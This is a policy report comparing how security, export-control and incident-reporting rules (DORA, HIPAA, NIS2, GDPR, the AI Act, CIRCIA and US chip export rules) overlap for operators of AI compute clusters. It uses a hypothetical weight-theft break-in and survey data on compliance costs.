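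The word "unrestricted" appears to contradict Finland's law on electronic communications, according to a question published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor. Article 30 lets the parties agree on "alternative assurance levels" if an inspection would affect other clients' rights. More detailed rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) allow a bank to use certificates and the operator's own audit reports, but not as its only evidence over time. The bank must also keep the right to carry out an audit itself, though several customers may share one audit.

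Even banks under the same law can ask an operator for different things. Article 30 lists the subjects a contract must cover but leaves performance targets, notice periods and the frequency of inspections to the parties. Each bank also decides what mix of audits, certificates and other evidence it needs. An operator with 50 bank customers could therefore face 50 versions of the same duty. The parties must consider standard clauses written by public authorities, which would reduce the variation, but they do not have to use them.

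Contract terms also depend on bargaining power. A large cloud company can offer every bank the same document, while a smaller operator is more likely to have to work from each bank's draft. A&O Shearman warns customers that large cloud companies can often change their general terms unilaterally.

### Health records and defence contracts

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, requires a hospital to sign a "business associate agreement" with any company, such as a compute operator, that stores or processes patient records for it. The operator must promise to protect electronic records under HIPAA's Security Rule, report breaches and obtain the same promises from its subcontractors. When the contract ends, the operator must return or destroy the records if feasible. These duties apply even if the operator holds only encrypted records and has no key.

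HIPAA gives the government more direct power over an operator than DORA usually does. The Department of Health and Human Services can examine the operator's records and fine it, whereas most suppliers under DORA answer mainly to the bank. But HIPAA gives a hospital fewer rights than DORA gives a bank. It does not entitle the hospital to audit the operator, and it does not require patient records to stay in a particular country. Hospitals can negotiate for audit rights and limits on where records are kept, so their contracts vary too.

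Defence contracts are stricter about who handles the data. They often involve controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings of a weapon's parts, which is not secret but which contractors must still protect. A contractor that holds this information must meet 110 security requirements from a NIST catalogue. If it stores the information with a cloud provider, the provider must offer protection equivalent to a standard level of FedRAMP approval. After a cyber incident, the Department of Defense can demand access to equipment for forensic analysis.

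For years, most contractors assessed their own compliance. The department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme adds independent assessments for many of them in a phase scheduled to begin in November 2026.

According to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, the annual US defence law for 2026 emphasises personnel controls more than technical measures. GovWin advises contractors to check the citizenship of everyone who works on the defence department's cloud contracts and to prepare for audits of their subcontractors. Two identical clusters could therefore differ in their suitability for defence work because of the citizenship of the staff who maintain them.

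### Export controls on chips and rented compute

For years, the US restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but not the rental of the same chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not legally buy without a licence. The restriction on purchases already applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as the bureau confirmed in guidance described in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

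The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

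Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H200 performs nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Roughly 760 H200s would reach the threshold, a small share of the chips in a modern AI cluster.

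The calculation covers compute at a single site or across data centres that work together as one system. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips for European customers would need a licence before renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company. Operators that already provide such services have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

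The rule requires "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership, so operators must find out who owns their customers. A customer's assurance may not be enough if other signs suggest that someone will misuse the chips, according to an analysis by law firm Morgan Lewis summarised in PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026).

The new licence requirement applies to overseas data centres, while general know-your-customer duties for US cloud providers are less settled. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, from 2024, would have required US cloud providers to verify their customers' identities and, according to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal does not appear to have become final, but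 lawyers still advise US operators to investigate tenants and cloud customers using the government's published warning signs.

The rules could still change. The November rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) describes a bill that would extend export controls to remote access by statute. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it still needs Senate approval. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article published by Senator Banks's office, reported in July that senators planned to add several other chip bills to the annual defence bill.

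### Security conditions on chips sent abroad

The US has tried several ways to make foreign data centres protect its chips. In 2024, the bureau created a scheme to approve data centres in advance if they met strict physical and cybersecurity standards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. Exporters could ship to an approved site without a separate licence each time. The broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added baseline security obligations for approved operators from January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, 2025). The government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

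Individual licences can also include security conditions. In November 2025, the US Department of Commerce allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls this mandate vague and argues for publishing the requirements so that companies can plan investments. The institute wants more AI infrastructure in the Gulf, but publishing them would also help anyone comparing security rules. The government could do so without revealing how a particular site meets the requirements.

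The US has published more about its conditions for exporting chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of chips such as the H200, which the US had presumed it would refuse. Applicants must describe the recipient's physical security and customer checks, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before shipment. The recipient must also limit rentals of its compute to prevent unauthorised access. However, the rule sets no standard for how strong the site's defences must be, so an operator can describe them without knowing whether officials will consider them sufficient.

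Applicants must also name remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent is in, any of eight countries, including China and Russia. The bureau therefore learns who might misuse the chips, but not which hospitals or banks depend on them.

### Foreign investors and bulk data

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for national-security risks. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns that even a minority stake in a data centre can prompt a review. The data centre's location may also matter, for example if it is near a listed military site. The committee can make approval conditional on security measures, which it negotiates for each deal and generally keeps confidential. So two similar data centres may have different duties because one has a foreign investor.

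The Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, prohibits or restricts transactions that could give China, Russia and four other countries, or people and companies linked to them, access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. For most health data, the threshold is records on more than 10,000 people. The program's audit and reporting requirements took effect in October 2025.

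An operator could come under the programme by hiring a Chinese maintenance company whose engineers can access hospital records. Some employment, supplier and investment agreements remain legal if the parties follow CISA's security requirements. The operator has to check its own staff and suppliers as well as its customers.

Commerce can also restrict technology from countries of concern in US supply chains. Officials had shown interest in specific rules for data centres, but according to PYMNTS they had not finalised any by June 2026.

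### One cluster with three customers

Suppose an operator in Virginia rents parts of one cluster to a German bank, a US hospital and a Californian AI developer. The bank uses its part to detect payment fraud, which it considers a critical function. The hospital summarises patient records, and the developer trains its next model. Developers' contracts are confidential, so the table is based on the assumption that this developer asks for measures similar to those in the EU's code of practice for advanced models.

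| Subject | Bank, under DORA | Hospital, under HIPAA | AI developer, by contract | How the demands relate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | Measures to protect confidentiality | Access controls, with encryption where appropriate | Encrypted weights and very few people with access | Largely duplicate |
| Recovery | Tested contingency plans | Contingency plan and backups | Protected copies of the unfinished model | Largely duplicate |
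| Location | Named countries or regions, with notice of changes | No fixed location | Register of every device holding unreleased weights | Differ in detail |
| End of contract | Transition period and return of data | Return or destruction of records | Deletion of every copy of the weights | Differ in detail |
| Inspection | Unrestricted access for the bank, its auditor and its regulator | Government access to relevant records | No outsiders near the weights | Can conflict |
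| Simulated attacks | Participation in the bank's tests | Regular security evaluations | No tests that could expose the weights | Can conflict |

The operator can meet the duplicate demands with the same equipment. A single system for storing encryption keys could protect the bank's transactions, the patient records and the model weights. But each customer may still ask for separate proof that it works.

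Differences in detail need more care, but the operator can often satisfy everyone by following the strictest version of a requirement. For example, it could keep a precise register of devices for the developer and use it to tell the bank where its data is. This does not always work, because if the operator applied the developer's deletion rule to the bank's data, it might destroy records the bank needed to move its fraud detection elsewhere.

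Inspection causes the most serious conflict. The bank's auditor has good reason to examine the management plane, because a fault there could stop the fraud detection. But the same systems may control the servers holding the developer's weights, and the developer wants its contract to keep outsiders away from them. Under DORA, other contracts must not limit the bank's inspection rights, so the operator could not fully honour its promises to both the bank and the developer.

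DORA lets the parties agree on alternative assurance levels. They could, for example, arrange escorted visits or have one vetted auditor examine the shared systems for several customers. The operator could also remove other customers' details from the records it shows. For simulated attacks, DORA allows pooled tests under special arrangements if an ordinary test might endanger other customers. These compromises still require the developer to trust an outsider. If the developer refuses, the operator can give it separate servers and a separate management network, but can then move spare capacity between customers less freely.

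If a fourth customer had defence contracts, the bank's German auditors might not be allowed to see the systems used for defence work because of their nationality, even if DORA gave them the right to inspect all the shared systems.

Moving the cluster abroad could turn a contractual conflict into a legal one. Suppose the cluster were in Malaysia and the bank had a Chinese parent. If the bank used more compute than the November rule allows without a licence, and the US refused one, the operator might have to cut the bank off even though their contract would promise a transition period. DORA's detailed rules require banks to consider the risk of embargoes and sanctions before signing a contract. This may help banks plan for a sudden loss of service, but it does not remove the conflict.

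### Justified and accidental differences

A difference between two rules is justified if removing it would defeat the purpose of one of them, and accidental if both authorities could adopt the same wording and still achieve their aims. Regulators can harmonise accidental differences without losing anything important, but many rules contain both kinds of difference.

The bank has a transition period because a sudden loss of service could disrupt payments, while the hospital has a right to have records destroyed because patient records left on an operator's machines could expose private information. Needs also differ over inspection. Supervisors need to know whether a bank's systems are safe, while a developer needs to limit access to its weights. Common wording cannot remove that tension, but it could settle in advance what an inspector may see and how to vet the inspector.

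A bank and a hospital rarely need different kinds of proof that the same backup system works. If one asks for a test report in March and the other asks for a differently formatted report in June, the differences probably come from their templates and audit calendars. Many differences between banks' requests under DORA probably have the same cause. Banks may need different recovery times, but they can use the same definition of a successful backup test.

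Two US rules test foreign ownership differently. The Justice Department's data programme covers a foreign company if owners linked to the listed countries together hold at least 50% of it. The export rule depends on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. If two unrelated Chinese companies each owned 30% of a customer based in Singapore, the customer would fall under the data programme but might not have a Chinese ultimate parent under the export rule. Both agencies want to know whether a rival state could influence the customer, so they could probably share one ownership test. They could still keep separate lists of countries, because a country that poses a military threat may not be equally able to exploit personal data.

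Some apparent inconsistencies are justified. HIPAA no longer protects patient records once a hospital has removed names and other identifying details to the law's standard, but the Justice Department's programme still covers those records in bulk, even if they are also encrypted. HIPAA mainly protects each patient's privacy, whereas the department fears that a foreign government could re-identify people or learn from the data as a whole. Using HIPAA's definition for both could let foreign governments obtain data that the programme now keeps from them, while using the department's would make it harder for hospitals to share anonymised records for ordinary medical research.

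## One security incident under many reporting rules

After a break-in at an AI data centre, several companies may have to report the same events to different authorities, each with its own deadline and form. But most of those authorities might never learn of a theft of model weights, because many reporting rules apply only if a service stops, personal data leaks or someone is hurt.

### An invented break-in

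Suppose a US-listed operator rents out a cluster with sites in Virginia and Frankfurt, and has its main EU office in Frankfurt. A German bank uses the cluster to detect payment fraud. A privately owned Californian developer with annual revenue above $500 million uses the same cluster to train a model above the AI Act's threshold. The developer already sells an earlier version of the model in the EU and has signed the EU's code of practice.

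At 02:00 on a Monday, Frankfurt time, an intruder uses an engineer's stolen password to enter the management plane and starts copying the new model's weights from the Virginia site. Nobody notices, so no reporting deadline starts to run. At 09:00 the intruder restarts servers in Frankfurt. The bank's fraud detection stops for three hours, which delays payments for 150,000 customers.

The operator's engineers discover the login at 10:00 and warn the bank. By 13:00 the bank has classified the disruption as a major incident, and the operator has confirmed that the intruder opened the bank's payment records. The operator does not learn from its logs until Wednesday at 10:00 that about a tenth of the weights left the Virginia site. It tells the developer, and on Friday the operator's managers decide that the incident matters to their investors.

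### The operator's reports

NIS2 requires the operator to report "significant" incidents. Article 23, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines these as incidents that have caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. The 2024 regulation for cloud and data centre providers adds numerical thresholds, such as a cloud service being completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, according to A&O Shearman's *EU digital providers under NIS2 get final implementing regulation on cybersecurity*.

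An intrusion can also count as a reportable incident before any service fails. The criteria listed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, include successful and apparently malicious access that could cause severe disruption. The operator's deadlines therefore run from 10:00 on Monday, when it found the login. It must send the national authority an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The European Union's *CER directive* (2022), on critical entities, also sets a 24-hour deadline, but it exempts digital infrastructure, so the operator doesn't have to file a second set of reports.

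The operator would have a similar duty in the US under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. Companies would have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). CISA's 2024 draft rule covered any "substantial" loss of a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

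CIRCIA's reporting duties do not yet apply because CISA has not issued the final rule. The agency missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and then the September 2026 target reported in Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Many commenters on the draft asked for a narrower scope, while IAPS wants the government to ensure that the rule covers AI data centres.

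Because the operator is a listed company, it also has to inform investors. Under a 2023 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), it must publish the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a "material" incident within four business days. That period starts when the company decides the incident is material, a decision it must not delay unreasonably. The US attorney general can postpone publication if it would endanger national security or public safety.

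UK rules would apply if the break-in had also affected a site in London. Under the 2018 regulations, a cloud provider has 72 hours to tell the Information Commissioner about an incident with a substantial impact on its service. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require data centre operators to send Ofcom a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre.

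Other customers or suppliers might also have to report the incident. Planned US rules would give government contractors 72 hours to report a breach (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*). If the intruder had exploited a flaw in the servers' firmware instead of using a stolen password, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would have given the manufacturer 24 hours to report the flaw.

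### The bank's reports

DORA requires the bank, not the operator, to report a major incident to its financial supervisor. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either passes two further thresholds or involves malicious access that could lead to a loss of data. The example incident passes the thresholds for downtime (two hours for systems that support a critical function) and customers affected (100,000).

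The bank must send its first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final one a month later. The bank depends on the operator for most of the facts, such as how the intruder got in, so its first notice will probably include little about the cause.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies because the intruder opened payment records. The operator must tell the bank without undue delay. The bank then has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the bank must also tell the customers. So the bank reports the same incident to two German authorities, one concerned mainly with the payment system and the other with the people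 whose records the intruder saw.

### The developer's reports

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk, as the Act defines it, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

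The code of practice also sets deadlines. A developer who signs it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, and the code lists the theft of weights as an example. The developer's report describes the harm, the model involved and the chain of events. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours. A Californian report has to include the date, a short description and why the incident qualifies. This incident does not qualify in California, because the state's definition includes theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's amended law follows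 that definition closely.

### The deadlines in order

The timeline assumes that each company uses all the time it has and that no public holidays intervene.

| Latest time | Rule | Who reports to whom | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 17:00 | DORA, first notice | Bank to German financial supervisor | Time, description and thresholds passed |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | NIS2, early warning | Operator to German cybersecurity agency | Whether the cause seems malicious and whether other countries are affected |
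| Tuesday, 10:00 | UK bill, first notice (not in force; London site only) | Operator to Ofcom | Basic facts |
| Thursday, 10:00 | NIS2, notification | Operator to German cybersecurity agency | Severity, impact and technical traces of the attack |
| Thursday, 10:00 | CIRCIA (not in force) | Operator to CISA | Systems affected, methods used and impact |
| Thursday, 10:00 | UK bill, full notice (not in force; London site only) | Operator to Ofcom | Fuller account of the incident and its effects |
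| Thursday, 13:00 | GDPR | Bank to data protection authority | People and records affected, likely consequences and remedies |
| Thursday, 17:00 | DORA, intermediate report | Bank to German financial supervisor | Updated impact and recovery |
| Saturday, 10:00 | New York (from 2027) | Developer to state office | No report due, as nobody was hurt |
| Second Monday, 10:00 | AI Act's code of practice | Developer to AI Office | Harm, model involved and chain of events |
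| Second Thursday | SEC | Operator to the public | Nature, scope, timing and material impact |
| Third Thursday | California | Developer to Office of Emergency Services | No report due, as nobody was hurt |
| About five weeks after the break-in | NIS2 and DORA, final reports | Operator and bank, separately | Root cause and remedies |

Three of the deadlines fall at the same moment on the first Thursday, but only because the operator discovered the login and immediately recognised how serious it was. The SEC's clock would start much later if the managers needed a month to judge the effect on investors. Two companies can therefore report days apart even when both comply with rules that allow the same number of hours.

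The German cybersecurity agency also receives its early warning a day before anyone discovers that the weights were stolen, so it will learn of the theft only if the operator updates its report. The AI Office may hear of the theft from the developer without learning that the same intruder stopped a bank's fraud detection.

### A theft that interrupts nothing

Suppose instead that the intruder only copied the weights, without restarting any servers or opening the bank's records. The bank would probably have nothing to report under DORA. The developer would still have no duty to report the incident in California or New York, although California requires large developers to describe publicly how they protect unreleased weights from this kind of theft.

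Whether NIS2 requires a report depends on who owns the weights and who runs the machines. The 2024 regulation counts an incident as significant if it could expose the reporting company's trade secrets. Here the weights are the developer's secret, not the operator's, so the incident would not meet this criterion. But cloud providers must also report malicious breaches of confidentiality involving data connected with their service, which probably includes a customer's weights. If the developer had trained the model in its own data centre, NIS2's rules for data centres would apparently not apply.

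Under the GDPR, the duty to report depends on whether the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, concluded in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A developer might therefore need a technical study to find out whether it has to report the incident, and the 72-hour deadline leaves little time for one.

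The AI Act's own definition also fits the copying of model weights poorly. Copying leaves the original weights intact, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether it causes serious harm to property. The code of practice removes this doubt for the companies that signed it, but other companies could more easily conclude that they had nothing to report.

In the US, the theft might not trigger any duty to inform the government. The draft CIRCIA rule would probably cover it as a substantial loss of confidentiality, but the rule is not in force. The SEC's rule would not apply to the developer because it is privately owned, and the operator might decide that losing a customer's property was not material to its own investors. IAPS reports that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no links to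 a foreign government. OpenAI may have been right, but an intelligence agency would have been better able to check for such links.

Definitions based on harm sometimes make sense. A rule that required a report for every failed login would flood a small agency with trivial cases, and California's legislators were mainly concerned with catastrophes. Model weights are unusual, though, because the harm from a theft may come months later, when someone else runs the model. By then it could be hard to trace the harm to the break-in.

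### Official comparisons of the rules

The Department of Homeland Security's 2023 report *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government* counted 45 US federal reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that agencies had proposed. No company faces all of them, since many apply to a single industry. But one incident at a utility can still require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber's account of a 2026 panel held by Congress's audit office.

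The department proposed a model definition of a reportable incident that agencies could adopt where the law allowed. The definition covers a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, as well as disrupted services, exposed personal information and possible disruption to other critical infrastructure. The theft of model weights would probably qualify even if every service kept running. The department also recommended a 72-hour reporting deadline and a common form.

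In 2024, EU and US officials compared these recommendations with NIS2. According to the OECD, their assessment covers six areas. It compares which incidents companies must report, when each deadline starts and ends, what a report must contain and how companies submit it. It also compares how authorities combine the reports and what the public learns.

The hypothetical break-in shows why the officials needed all six. Both systems would require the operator to report within 72 hours, but only NIS2 also requires an early warning within 24 hours. Both require details of the impact and method of attack, so the two reports could share much of their content. The reporting mechanism matters because the reports go to different agencies through different channels. Aggregation, or combining reports into statistics, works only if both authorities count the same things. Public disclosure can affect the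 defence because an announcement may alert the intruder that the operator has noticed the break-in.

On the US side, the comparison examined the department's recommendations, not the 45 requirements that companies actually had to follow. It could therefore make the two governments' approaches seem more alike than they would to an operator filling in the forms.

### The EU's single entry point

The European Commission proposed a more practical remedy in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Companies would submit the reports required by NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and other laws through one portal run by ENISA, which would pass them to the right authorities. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many". According to *Regulatory Simplification*, by the Spanish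 telecoms company Telefónica, the proposal did not include AI incident reports. The developer in the example would therefore still report to the AI Office separately.

A portal changes where a company sends its report, but the company must still work out whether it has to report. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis by the law firm Kennedys, explains that the proposal leaves NIS2's triggers, required contents and deadlines unchanged. The bank would still have to check the morning's events against DORA's thresholds and then against the GDPR's. A theft that met no law's definition of a reportable incident would not enter the portal.

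The proposal would also change the GDPR so that companies had to report only high-risk breaches, within 96 hours instead of 72. This would reduce the number of reports but move the GDPR's deadline further from those in NIS2 and DORA.

Six governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed the portal in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that companies trust their national response teams, which both collect reports and help victims, and that most companies operate in only one or a few countries. They also warned that storing information about the weaknesses of organisations in 27 countries in one place would create an attractive target. Instead, they wanted governments to align deadlines and forms, then harmonise definitions and agree on a common set of data.

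The security concern is serious because early reports may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The point about domestic companies is weaker for AI compute, where the largest operators work in many countries. The governments' order of work is also difficult in practice, because definitions sit in separate laws that took years to negotiate. A portal could save some effort in the meantime.

Member states largely sided with the critics. In October 2026 they agreed on a negotiating position that replaces the EU portal with an entry point in each country (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The position also seeks a more harmonised framework for notifications, including cross-border ones. An EU-level information point would accompany the national ones, and talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times'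 *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

National entry points would help the German bank, which could report to two German authorities in one place. They would help less when an operator has incidents in several countries. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, Czechia welcomed each state's freedom to set up its entry point to suit its own needs. That freedom could produce 27 different systems unless the governments agree on a common form.

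### CIRCIA's agreements between agencies

CIRCIA deals with duplication through a form of mutual recognition. A company would not have to report to CISA if it had already given another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe. CISA and the other agency must first sign an agreement and have a way to share the reports.

The similarity test limits what the agreements can achieve. A contractor's detailed report to another agency within 72 hours might qualify. The operator's SEC filing probably would not, since it comes later and omits most technical details. Reports to the German authorities would not count either, because the exemption covers only U.S. federal agencies. California's law similarly lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of a separate state report.

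The agreements cannot relieve anyone of a duty until the final rule takes effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA has also improved its form for voluntary reports. Since November, the form has described attackers' behaviour using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of methods, which should make reports easier to compare. Mascellino notes that the agency did not say whether it would use the same form under CIRCIA.

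### A common format for financial incidents

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, published a common format for incident reports in April 2025. The Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) has 99 data fields, 51 of them optional. The fields cover the reporting company, the incident, its impact and its cause, and a company can fill in more of them as it learns more. The board also published a machine-readable version so that regulators' computers can process reports from different countries.

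FIRE covers both operational failures and attacks, which makes it useful in the first hours of an incident, when nobody may know whether a server failed or an intruder restarted it. The board designed it so that suppliers outside finance could use it too. If the operator and the bank both described the Frankfurt outage in FIRE's terms, a supervisor could compare the start time, affected services and suspected cause without translating one form into another.

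Regulators can adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none, and the board plans a workshop in 2027 to discuss their experience. The format does not set deadlines or decide which incidents companies must report. It also has no dedicated field for stolen model weights, so the operator would have to describe them under a general heading for compromised data. Regulators could add one fairly easily, but they would receive the information only from companies legally required to report.

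## What surveys and cost estimates show about operators and customers

Companies that complain about overlapping security rules often cite two figures. Security chiefs in US finance reportedly spend 30% to 50% of their time on compliance, and the EU's NIS2 directive reportedly costs companies €31.2 billion a year. Both figures cover all regulation, and fragmentation accounts for only part of each. If an operator spends €1 million on backup systems and another €50,000 proving to a second regulator that they work, harmonised rules could save only the €50,000. None of the main studies separates these two costs, and none gives a figure for AI compute.

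### Time and money in the United States

In 2023, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) asked for comments on conflicting cybersecurity rules. The 86 respondents, many of them trade associations, together represented more than 15,000 businesses and other organisations. One respondent, the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, wrote that many security chiefs in its sector spent 30% to more than 50% of their time on compliance, according to ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024). The summary gives no sample size or method for this claim. The OECD repeated the claim in 2026, but referred to "some" security chiefs and did not mention that it came from finance, one of the most heavily regulated sectors.

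Time spent on compliance can also improve security. For example, if a regulator requires a security chief to check who can log in to the management plane, the check still protects the operator.

Companies with complaints also had the most reason to answer. R Street (2024), a free-market think tank, analysed the same 86 responses and found that most respondents still preferred collaborative rules for their own sector to a single approach for everyone. Some duplication would therefore remain even if the government did what they wanted.

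The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, held two panels in May 2025 with 12 industry representatives. In GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), "a few" participants, meaning two to four, said that compliance took upwards of 50% of their staff's time. A few also said that some organisations spent tens of millions of dollars on it. Only one participant came close to describing duplication, saying that up to seven auditors could ask an organisation in their sector for the same information. A few participants also saw a benefit in regulations, saying that executives had been reluctant to invest in security before regulations required it.

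A third panel, in September 2025, had seven members from different sectors, including information technology. Their views were much the same as those of the earlier panels, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), published in March. One participant's sector already had to report incidents within an hour, and CIRCIA, the pending federal reporting law, would require a second report. In September 2026, representatives of three sectors told GAO that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much more difficult, according to Geller's *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (2026). These discussions help explain how duplication arises, but they involved too few people to show how common it is.

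GAO has also counted the rules, which avoids relying on companies' opinions. A separate July report, also titled *Cybersecurity Regulations* (GAO, 2026), identifies 117 federal regulations from 37 agencies. Of these, 80 contain at least 125 reporting requirements: 48 for incidents, 52 for security plans and other technical information, and 25 for audits and similar reviews. GAO calls the requirements "potentially" duplicative because the number that apply to a company depends on its business. An operator that serves several federal agencies, for example, might have to send each one similar audit results. The count does not include costs, and GAO's keyword search may have missed some rules. According to Cybersecurity Dive, GAO expects CIRCIA to make the redundancy worse without harmonisation.

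Duplicate rules may also distort security decisions. The National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of industry executives who advise the president, studied this in its *Measuring and Incentivizing Report* (2024). According to the OECD, NSTAC found that many standards require the same or similar controls, and that security teams often choose between controls based on which carries the least regulatory risk. An operator might, for example, postpone work on its accelerators' firmware, which no auditor checks, to prepare another report on its passwords. But NSTAC also found that market forces alone were "insufficient" to make private companies invest as much as national security requires, according to CyberScoop.

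### ENISA's survey of European organisations

The largest survey is from ENISA. *NIS Investments 2024* (Drougkas, Komzaite and colleagues, 2024) describes telephone interviews with security experts and managers at 1,350 organisations, 50 in each EU member state, so Malta has as many respondents as Germany. The interviewers asked for rough estimates of spending, and the typical organisation spent about €1.4 million on information security in 2023.

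According to the survey, 89% of organisations would need more cybersecurity staff to comply with NIS2. An organisation counts towards this figure whether it needs one more person or fifty. Since 38% said they needed no extra budget for NIS2, some organisations must have expected to find the staff without new money. The answers were forecasts, because most governments had not yet written the directive into national law.

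ENISA also asked which of NIS2's requirements would be hardest to meet. Of the organisations surveyed, 49% named business continuity, 49% named the handling of software vulnerabilities, and only 4% named incident reporting. They seem to have worried more about the security work than about the paperwork. But the question covered only NIS2, so the answers don't show how hard it would be to report one incident under four laws.

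Many respondents also had no recent experience of reporting. In digital infrastructure, the sector that includes cloud and data centre providers, 28% had reported an incident to their national authority. Another 55% had a duty to report but had never had a qualifying incident. Conflicting deadlines are probably a small burden for most operators in an ordinary year but a heavy one during a crisis, when the same engineers have to stop the attack and supply the facts for several reports. Audits are a steadier expense because they recur even without an incident.

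Public funding is an advantage of the survey, but ENISA helps governments carry out NIS2, so it is not a neutral observer. The survey's main limitation here is that none of these questions asked about conflicts between countries or laws, so an organisation that operated in one country under one law could have given the same answers.

### Frontier Economics' estimate for NIS2

The €31.2 billion figure comes from a model in *Assessing the Economic Impact of EU Initiatives on Cybersecurity* (2023), a study by the consultancy Frontier Economics. Huawei, a Chinese network equipment maker, commissioned it. Several EU countries restrict equipment from suppliers they consider risky, and the study argues against such restrictions.

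Frontier estimated what companies would spend each year on extra staff, outside services, software and hardware to comply with NIS2. The total equals 0.31% of turnover in the affected sectors, and €29.9 billion of it falls on sectors that the previous directive did not cover. Companies would bear these costs even if all 27 member states had passed identical laws. Frontier discusses fragmentation as a separate obstacle to trade, but its trade model includes only compliance costs and restrictions on foreign suppliers, so Frontier does not estimate what differences between national laws add.

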